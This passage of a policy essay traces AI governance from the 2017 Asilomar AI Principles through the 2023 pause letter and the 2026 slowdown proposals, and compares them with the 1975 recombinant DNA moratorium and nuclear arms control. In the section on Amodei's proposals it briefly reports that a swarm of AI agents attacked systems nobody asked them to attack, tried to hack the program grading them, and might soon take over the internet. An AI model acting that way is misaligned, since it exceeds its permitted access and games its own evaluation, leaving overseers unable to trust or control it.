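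In August 2018 California's legislature adopted *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution by state Assembly member Kevin Kiley. The resolution expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy on it. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to Kiley. In the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), Kiley said that the resolution would help reinforce California's competitive edge in AI. The Institute called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

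No legislator voted against the 2018 resolution. Five years later the Assembly passed a nearly identical one by 74 votes to 0, and Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records no action after the resolution was referred to a Senate committee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis prepared for the second resolution, lists that year's bills that would have had practical effects. Two of them, one to regulate automated decision tools and one to create a state office for AI, had stalled in the committees that review spending. Legislators' unanimous support for the principles is therefore poor evidence that they were ready to require anyone to follow them.

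### Blue and Hogan's critique

Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan make the fullest case against the principles. They argue that the Future of Life Institute copied both the format and the faults of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where invited experts met and announced principles.

Blue and Hogan argue that the Future of Life Institute used the principles to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a leading priority today. They think this draws attention away from harms AI already causes and from the companies responsible for them.

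They also object that the process restricted public participation. The Institute published the principles and many of the talks, but the public had no chance to shape the agenda. Blue and Hogan add that the organisers left out leading critics of the industry and the perspectives of the disadvantaged groups that AI harms most.

Finally, they argue that the process strengthened industry's control over the rules for AI, because all the people and institutions that coordinated it had "vested financial interests in AI development".

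### Checking the critique against the record

Blue and Hogan get several facts wrong. They give the attendance as over 1,000, about six times the number in the Institute's records. Correcting this error helps their argument about participation, since a meeting of 160 invited people is more exclusive than one of 1,000.

Other corrections weaken Blue and Hogan's case that critics were missing from the meeting. They list Meredith Whittaker as absent, but the caption published by Conn places her in the front row of the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whose book they cite on the environmental harm caused by AI, spoke on a panel about law. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch both had speakers on the policy panel, and the Union's director, Anthony Romero, signed the principles. Few critics attended, and attending did not mean they approved of the result, but the organisers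 clearly did not exclude them all.

Blue and Hogan write that much of the programme concerned the permissibility of innovation, the inevitability of superintelligent AI and "ways to circumvent regulation". The published schedule doesn't support the claim about regulation. The organisers asked the law session how to update legal systems and treaties so that they are fairer and keep pace with AI, and the legal scholar Matt Scherer spoke about protecting the public from AI's risks.

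Blue and Hogan's charge of agenda-setting is partly right. The blogger's account suggests that the organisers did want to make research on superintelligence respectable, and Weld's complaint shows that a signatory noticed. But 13 of the 23 principles are in the ethics group, which covers privacy, civil liberties, judicial decisions and autonomous weapons, all current issues in 2017. Blue and Hogan's criticism of how these principles are worded is stronger. The privacy principle, for example, gives people rights over data they generate but not over data that others collect about them.

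On industry control, they overstate the organisers' financial interests. Of the seven members of the scientific committee, three worked for Microsoft, Google and IBM, and four were academics with no company listed beside their names. The approval threshold is better evidence for their case. Around 20 of the speakers on the conference programme came from technology companies or from OpenAI, so together they could have blocked any principle. There is no evidence that they did, but a binding limit on the companies would have needed some of their votes to pass.

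### Rules in 1975 and principles in 2017

Neither meeting could make law, but a biologist could use the 1975 statement to determine whether an experiment needed a safety cabinet or was temporarily off limits. The AI principles contain no such instructions to help developers decide whether to train a new model, how to test it, or when to stop.

The biologists' recommendations became binding only when the NIH made its guidelines a condition of funding and Cambridge passed a law. Nobody did the equivalent for the AI principles. A company that breaks one loses no money or licence and answers to no oversight board. Hibbard was unusual in 2017 for asking how anyone would enforce a rule on AI. He suggested that governments search for advanced AI systems, as they do for nuclear weapons, and identify them by their heavy use of processors, electricity and network capacity.

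A research agency could not have repeated what the NIH did, because companies paid for much of the leading work in AI. The Future of Life Institute gave research grants and held a workshop for the recipients just before the conference. It could have made the principles a condition of those grants, but the recipients were mostly studying how to make AI safe, so they least needed restraining.

Commercial interests were present at both meetings. David Baltimore recalled, in slides for a talk almost fifty years after the first meeting, collected in NIH's *Session I Keynote Baltimore* (2022), that it had taken "little imagination" to see the scientific value of recombinant DNA, and that it would also create new industries. But few participants in 1975 knew about Stanford's patent application. In 2017 the participants included people who ran some of the world's richest companies, and everyone knew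 it. That openness is an improvement on 1975, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, and the companies had far more to lose from a strict rule than university biologists did.

On the first three points, the 2017 conference offered less protection than the 1975 one. This supports Blue and Hogan's distrust of self-governance, but it also counts against their comparison, because they treat 2017 as a repetition of the 1975 model when it lacked the features that made the 1970s rules work.

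### The race among the signatories

The race-avoidance principle is the easiest to compare with what attendees did next, because several of them were running competing frontier labs within a few years. Hassabis and Musk signed the principles, and the Institute also counted research leaders at OpenAI among the endorsers. Amodei left OpenAI and went on to lead Anthropic.

In March 2023 the Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months, and it quoted one of the Asilomar principles in support. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reports that many leading figures, including Hassabis, did not sign, and that Altman criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Musk signed it and then launched his own AI company. Two months after the letter, Altman,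 Hassabis and Amodei signed a 22-word statement that did not ask for a pause but said the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

These leaders described the danger but were mostly unwilling to stop their work because of it, whereas the biologists of 1974 described the danger and agreed to stop in the same letter.

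It is still hard to prove that anyone broke the race-avoidance principle. Under that principle, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but they may still compete and move fast. Because the field had no agreed standards for the most capable systems in 2017, a lab can race and still maintain that it has cut no corners. There is clearer evidence that developers have fallen short of the principle of fostering "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of how it had trained the model, and the Harvard International Review notes that it gave both competition and safety as reasons. The safety reason may have been sincere, but keeping methods secret because of competitors does not foster transparency among developers.

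Some participants had expected this problem. According to Slate Star Codex, people at the conference worried that two evenly matched teams would both skip safety tests, which suggested a need for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. They also realised that they had few contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, although Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, was on the programme. In July 2026 Amodei, his Anthropic colleague Jack Clark and Anca Dragan of Google, all of whom had been at Asilomar, signed the employees' letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. Their request suggests that voluntary cooperation had not been enough.

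### The Institute's turn to binding law

The Future of Life Institute has repeatedly supported regulation since the principles were published, which would be strange if they were a way to avoid it, as Blue and Hogan's argument implies. In October 2023 it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in asking for three US policies, under the title "AI Licensing for a Better Future". In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. During Anthropic's dispute with the US government in February 2026, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that safety must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write limits into law. In September 2026 the Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for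 negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

The 2025 statement goes much further than the 2017 superintelligence principle because it would make everyone wait, whereas the principle would let a developer with good intentions continue. The statement's requirement of public support also partly answers the complaint about participation, since it would give people outside the field a say in whether the work goes ahead.

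This record is strong evidence of the Institute's recent motives but weaker evidence of its motives in 2017, because organisations change their minds. The Institute may have tried voluntary principles first and turned to law when companies kept racing. It also did not abandon the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) cites them to the United Nations as a credential, describing them as one of the earliest sets of tools for governing AI.

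Blue and Hogan can also reply that the effect of the principles does not depend on the Institute's motives. A company could sign them, look responsible and oppose the laws that the Institute later wanted. Blue and Hogan's article gives little direct evidence that companies used the principles this way, and they would need examples, such as a lobbyist citing the principles against a bill. The article also blurs the important distinction between the Institute and the companies. By 2023 the Institute was asking the labs to stop training their most powerful models, and the leaders of most of those labs had declined.

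## Calls to pause or slow AI, 2023 to 2026

After the Future of Life Institute asked labs in 2023 to stop training their most powerful models, people argued that AI developers could pause dangerous research because biologists had done so in 1974. They made the same argument in autumn 2026, after the head of a frontier lab called for slower development.

The argument's history is sound if "pause" means postponing two types of experiment for seven months while scientists worked out safety rules. The lesson drawn is modest, only that a pause is possible. The claimed resemblance to AI is the weak point, since it depends on details such as who pays for the work and whether anyone could tell if a competitor cheated.

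### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

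According to Fortune (2023), more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. By 5 May there were 27,565 signatures. Some of the earliest were false. The letter had leaked onto social media before its release, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) said people had maliciously added names to the list. It also acknowledged that not all the real signatories agreed with every part of the letter.

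The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" mentions neither the 1975 Asilomar conference nor the atomic bomb. It refers to Asilomar only by quoting the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which say that advanced AI should be planned for and managed "with commensurate care and resources". The signatories wrote that society had "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies, and a footnote gives four examples: human cloning, changes to genes that children inherit, gain-of-function research and eugenics.

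These examples vary in how closely they match what the letter proposed. Eugenics was a political programme that governments abandoned only after it had injured a great many people. Human cloning and heritable gene editing are closer, but many countries forbid them by law, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui still announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Gain-of-function research is probably the best match for the letter's request that governments step in. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017, but it could do this because it was paying for the work.

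No leading lab announced a pause. Six months after the letter, the labs had not jointly written the safety protocols the signatories wanted, and they were still competing to build larger models.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The next large appeal came from employees of frontier labs, 1,134 of whom released a joint statement on 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later rose to 1,171. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that the labs might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

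The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Many reports got this wrong, including ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The mistake is understandable, because some signatories did want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

In 1974, Paul Berg and his co-signatories gave up some of their own experiments and asked other biologists to join them. The AI employees gave up nothing, so in Brigitte Nerlich's terms they made a request but no promise. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, which did not require them to change any training runs. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted more and wrote that labs should start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved.

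The joint statement, like the 2023 letter, mentions neither Asilomar nor the bomb. Two of the personal comments make nuclear comparisons. Gao likened AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", and Will Yager of Anthropic likened AI to splitting the atom, which also brought benefit and risk. Neither drew a lesson from what the atomic scientists did.

### Amodei's slowdown proposals

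Dario Amodei, who had signed the employees' statement, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

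He proposed three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

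Other lab leaders responded within hours. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m., Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman agreed at 12.30, and Demis Hassabis called it the right direction at 7 p.m. Berkowitz wondered whether the leaders agreed on what "slow" meant. President Trump rejected the idea two days later, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted by Hendrix, 2026, in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

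Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so he was not asking for the pause that the Future of Life Institute had wanted. He wrote that the idea of a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

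The biologists had a good reason to pause. They needed time to meet and write containment rules, and seven months was enough. The signatories of 2023 had a purpose too, which was to write safety protocols. If Amodei is right that nobody can learn much about dangerous AI until it is nearly dangerous, developers will have to slow down when they have the most to lose by doing so.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on the proposal. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training. Amodei still considered a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build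 powerful AI first.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go nearly far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks a very low level of risk would require many years of slower progress, and therefore a deal with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that Amodei asserted, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

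### Who brought up the biologists

When Amodei set out his three steps, he gave banking as the precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. He opened the November essay by recalling that he started his career as a biologist, but he did not mention Asilomar or the atomic bomb when he introduced his five principles.

Journalists and academics made the comparison with Asilomar. On 15 September, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, cited the 1975 conference as a case in which research didn't get ahead of people's understanding of its risks. In October, Fountain (2026) asked in an NPR story, *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' example. A day later KASU, a public radio station in Arkansas, aired a segment on the same theme, *What the AI race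 can learn from a historic pause* (2026). Other commentators made nuclear comparisons, and by the end of September Gibbons was arguing that these were misdirecting AI policy.

So it would be unfair to use these headlines to accuse Amodei or the 1,171 employees of hiding behind Asilomar's reputation. The banking precedent also suits Amodei's aims better. Bank supervisors work inside competing, profitable private companies that keep operating under supervision, whereas the biologists of 1974 had no supervisors and stopped some of their work.

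### The 1974 pause beside an AI pause

The table sets the biologists' pause beside the two main AI proposals.

| | Biologists, 1974 to 1975 | AI developers, 2023 and 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Eleven signatories in a small field; more than 140 scientists at the conference | Leaders of four large labs supported slowing down in September 2026; Meta and Chinese companies also build advanced models |
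| Who paid | In the United States, mostly the NIH | Mostly investors and customers |
| What would stop | Two listed types of experiment | 2023: training anything "more powerful than GPT-4"; 2026: nothing, but progress would slow |
| How others would notice a breach | Scientists knew each other's work; nobody inspected laboratories | Evaluators inside labs, and possibly monitoring of chips and data centres |
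| What would end it | A conference, seven months later | 2023: safety protocols, after at least six months; 2026: no fixed end |
| Commercial stakes | One patent application, which few scientists knew about | Companies competing for customers and preparing to sell shares |
| Foreign rivals | No open race; scientists from 16 countries attended the conference | The United States and China |

A slowdown may be easier to coordinate in AI than in recombinant DNA research because fewer organisations would have to agree. A few companies have the computing power to train the most capable models, whereas many university departments could do recombinant DNA research. The biologists took 13 months to get from their first vote of concern, in June 1973, to the letter that asked for a moratorium, while the leaders of four AI labs endorsed slower development in nine hours. But endorsing slower development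 is much easier than agreeing on its terms, which the labs had not done.

Who funds the research matters more. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists who worked on recombinant DNA in the 1970s had been in public institutions, and so could get together and voice their opinions. Quartz applied his point to AI in 2023, observing that most AI scientists work for private companies, which tend to be secretive. Berg had also warned that economic self-interest besets many issues in science, and this applies even more to frontier AI labs.

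The employees' statement shows that company scientists can still speak out together, but speaking out doesn't stop the work. A professor who put off an experiment in 1974 kept a salary and usually a grant, and Berg needed no investor's permission. A lab that stops training could lose customers to a rival within months. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The EconoTimes article argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, "but commercial rivals rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

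Biologists could tell whether an experiment was on the list in Berg's letter, but an AI developer in 2023 could not be sure what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. This was because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, and OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained GPT-4. A limit on computing power would have been clearer. Amodei's proposals are even harder to define, because every lab would keep working and the rule would limit how fast. Regulators enforcing his speed limit would have to decide when a new model was "much stronger" than the last one. Quartz argued that AI needed an industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research are hazardous, which is close to what the biologists had by February 1975.

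An AI pause could be easier to police than the biologists' pause was. In 1974 a scientist could have joined forbidden pieces of DNA at a bench without anyone noticing. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips and enormous data centres, which gives governments some leverage, as the EconoTimes article points out. Embedded evaluators could see much of what happens inside a lab. They might still miss a small team that finds a better training method, and a ban on large training runs wouldn't cover that team.

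Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the history of verifying nuclear arms agreements. He recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political agreement looks unlikely, and warns that definitions are tedious and critical. He also advises against planning only for the worst case. A system that had to catch every conceivable breach would probably never satisfy anyone, and the 1974 moratorium would certainly not have met that standard.

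The biologists also knew roughly when their pause would end, because Berg's letter asked for a conference early the next year. Amodei's slowdown would last until the risks were under control or China caught up. He wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. China's progress could therefore end the slowdown before anyone had found the danger to be smaller than feared.

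The largest difference between the 1974 moratorium and an AI slowdown is rivalry between countries. In 1974 hardly anyone in the West knew of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, so fear of losing to an enemy did not threaten the moratorium. That fear would threaten an AI slowdown from the first day. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept any deal that kept it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be prepared to use threats to bring about a mutual one. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other, but the hotline does not limit AI development in either country.

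### Stopping alone

Because a joint pause is so hard to arrange, some people think one lab should stop by itself. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, opposed this in *Against SURA* (October 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause. If that proved impossible, he would want the labs that care most about safety to be in the lead, so that they could stop together just before superintelligence and use their lead for safety research. He argues that a careful lab that stopped early would lose this second option and leave the field to less careful labs.

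Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. Irving argued that a lab could stop its most advanced training, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if no other lab followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving also doubted that labs would find it easier to promise to stop if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors were doing.

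Berg tried both methods. In 1971 he stopped alone, and less than two years later other scientists wanted to do the same kind of experiment with an easier technique, which supports Alexander. When Berg asked the whole field to wait in 1974, he could point out that he had already given up such an experiment himself. This probably made other biologists more willing to listen, which supports Irving up to a point. But Berg lost little by waiting, whereas a frontier lab that stopped for two years might fall behind, and its competitors would then have less reason to listen to it.

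### Who gains from a slowdown

The companies that called for a slowdown in 2026 were leading the AI race. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and had been profitable for two quarters in a row. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern, even if genuine, is a reason to stop trusting him with so much power.

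The EconoTimes article describes how a slowdown might help the leading companies. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The leading companies could also cut their heavy spending and recover the cost of their existing models. If progress was about to level off anyway, a safety pause would give them a convenient public explanation for it.

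They may also have hoped to avoid stricter limits imposed by law. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a law to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, and Berkowitz suggested that the industry might escape a crackdown "not on its terms" only by putting safety first. David Baltimore had given a similar reason for holding the 1975 conference. In both cases, people who wanted to continue their work proposed their own limits when legislators were considering, or might soon have considered, stricter ones.

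The main reply is that Amodei asked for government power over his own company. Companies that only want to protect themselves don't usually invite outsiders to watch their staff or ask for the state to have authority to stop their main product. His outline is also much stricter than the 2017 Asilomar principles, which were unenforceable. This answers the claim that the labs want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't fully answer the claim about competitors, since a rule can bind a large company and still hurt a small one more. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, which small companies can't afford to train.

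David Sacks, a former Trump official, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic believed what they said, they could slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have the rules written in their favour. Anthropic's six-week delay technically meets this test, but it was a small sacrifice if the AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days is about right. A sincere company could also fail the test, because it may want a rule for everyone but be unwilling to lose by following it alone. The employees had made this point in July.

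### Letting citizens set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose that a citizens' assembly, rather than the labs, decide how fast frontier AI advances. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both frontier labs and national governments.

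Landemore and Tang start from game theory. They think the AI race resembles a "stag hunt" more than the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter would rather share the stag, and goes after the hare only if he stops trusting the others. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that a lab or country can gain by racing on.

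Hunters in a stag hunt will stay without being forced if they are assured that the others are staying. Landemore and Tang say that for AI, this assurance requires verification and a witness that every side believes. Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide some of the verification. But the labs would bring in the evaluators and define the risk levels they judge against, so a competitor would have little reason to trust the results, and a rival government would have even less.

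The 1974 moratorium fits this description fairly well. Most biologists were willing to wait as long as others did, and they knew each other well enough to trust that the others would. Szilard's 1939 secrecy pact failed partly because the French physicists did not believe everyone would keep to it.

It is less clear that the AI race is a stag hunt, because that would require each side to prefer slowing down together to winning. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he would rather win, and if Salib is right, China would not accept a shared slowdown that left it behind. Leaders who think this way would race even if they were certain that the other side had stopped, so assurance is not enough. Landemore and Tang would have to persuade them that a lead could ruin the winner too.

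Critics have complained since 1975 that experts settle such questions among themselves, and the assembly would at least answer that complaint. Slowing down also has public support. Hendrix reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded the question differently, and a poll can't establish how much slower people would want AI to go once they had heard what they would have to give up. An assembly could take the time to consider that, as the Cambridge review board did with recombinant DNA in 1976.

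The Cambridge city council could turn its board's advice into law. A world assembly independent of governments would have no such backing unless governments agreed in advance to follow its advice. The board also took months to reach its recommendations, while Harvard waited to build its laboratory. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, governments would have to slow AI down before the assembly could meet.

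## Whether an imperfect precedent can still teach something

Every comparison of AI with the bomb or recombinant DNA fails at some point. A defender can accept this and still argue that a past case may be useful even if it doesn't closely resemble the present one.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Sophia Hatz (2025), a peace researcher at Uppsala University, makes this defence in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then checked the reference lists of the works she had selected. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with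 nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular AI weapons.

The 43 works address four problems. Some, including the studies by Grace and Ord, examine early nuclear technology and the first attempts to control it. Others deal with strategy between rival powers. Among these, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use a mathematical model that combines an arms race with a patent race, and find that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

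A third group proposes international institutions, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Most of these writers doubt that governments could copy the agency directly, because software is harder to track than uranium. Some suggest monitoring AI chips instead, although chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and the monitoring could miss a leaked trained model. The last group borrows from the regulation of nuclear power, suggesting, for example, that developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz finds this group the most optimistic.

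Her main conclusion is that these writers use the nuclear case in three ways that don't require it to closely resemble AI. They draw on it for concepts to analyse rivalry, treat it as a warning about what fails, and use it to widen the range of policies that people will consider.

Hatz's selection rules favour this conclusion because they would have excluded a scholar who studied nuclear history, decided that it had nothing to teach about AI and therefore recommended nothing. The review shows how 43 sets of writers used the analogy, but not whether their advice was better than it would have been had they studied AI directly, or whether it improved any government's decisions. Hatz writes that the comparison's "scholarly utility is clear", but a review of this kind cannot establish that.

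### How much likeness a lesson needs

A concept borrowed from a precedent can be useful even if the precedent doesn't closely resemble AI, but it provides little evidence about AI. The nuclear arms race helped Stafford and his colleagues build their model, but the model's value for AI depends on whether its assumptions hold for AI developers, and nuclear history can't establish that.

A warning drawn from a precedent requires more similarity than Hatz suggests, because the two cases must be alike on the point the warning depends on. Ord, for instance, warns developers not to postpone safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready. Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos, so even a very secure AI project would probably have rivals close behind it and little time left for safety work. This warning applies only if AI labs would leak about as badly as Los Alamos did, whether or not AI resembles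 a bomb in other ways.

Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. That is fair, but most of the knowledge then comes from studying AI, since one can learn that software is easy to copy without studying the IAEA. The supposed difference can also rest on bad history. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes a claim critics of the analogy often make, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. She replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. She also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They took more than a decade to create the IAEA.

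A precedent can widen the range of policies people consider even if it has little in common with AI. This use requires the least similarity, because it is enough that governments once took a drastic idea seriously. But a precedent can make bad ideas seem reasonable as well as good ones. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that drastic proposals for international control became official American policy in the 1940s. They also find that several American generals and newspaper columnists wanted to use force before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Someone who wants an international monopoly on AI chips can cite the proposals for international control to show that the idea isn't absurd, and someone who wants to bomb a rival's data centres can cite the calls for force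 in the same way.

### How officials have used history

Hatz is describing scholars, who have time to check a comparison, but officials often don't. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May argued that American policymakers generally used history badly because they seized on the first parallel that came to mind and didn't ask how it might mislead them.

May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later suggested some remedies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and then to list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs. They also advised officials to ask what new evidence would make them change their plans. Russell Alexander, a public health doctor, asked this in 1976, when American officials feared that a new swine flu would repeat the 1918 pandemic and planned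 to vaccinate the whole country. The officials had no good answer, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that did not occur.

Alexander's question applies well to AI. Someone who believes that the United States and China are racing to AGI could say in advance what evidence would show otherwise. The atomic scientists had not done this, and very little changed at Los Alamos when they learned that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

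*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, gives a reason to doubt that such tests are enough. Khong studied how President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided in 1965 to send large ground forces to Vietnam. Many of them had in mind the Korean War, which suggested that American troops could save a country from communist attack, but also that hitting the north too hard might bring in China. This helps explain why they chose to escalate gradually. Khong concluded that the analogies really influenced the decision, and that officials tended to choose them for superficial likenesses and keep them despite contrary evidence. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had set out in a long memorandum how South Vietnam differed from Korea, but he didn't persuade his colleagues.

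Hatz argues that scholars should keep examining the nuclear analogy because policymakers already use it. This is a sensible reply to people who would rather drop the subject, but Ball offered that kind of scrutiny from inside the government, and it failed.

### The Baruch Plan

The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1946 is a good test of these ideas, because people draw such different lessons from it. They were already drawing lessons in 1972, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* presented the failure as instructive for American officials preparing for a second round of arms talks with the Soviet Union.

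The international authority that Oppenheimer helped to design would have owned the world's uranium mines and spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history, the drafters said nothing about enforcement because they didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

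Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher. He added punishments that no country could veto, left mining to private companies, and wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first. The United States would eliminate its own bombs only when the authority could ensure that no other country could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned what the Soviets had and then withdrawn, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its technical progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

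The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko answered with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish its own violators. Neither side could accept the other's terms. At the end of December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so Baruch's plan went no further.

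#### As proof that international control is hopeless

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about lessons for AI, comes close to this reading. It concludes that even the best negotiators, acting in good faith, may achieve nothing, especially with dictatorships. But it suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, is more pessimistic. It uses other cases, German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control, to predict that China would cheat on an AI agreement.

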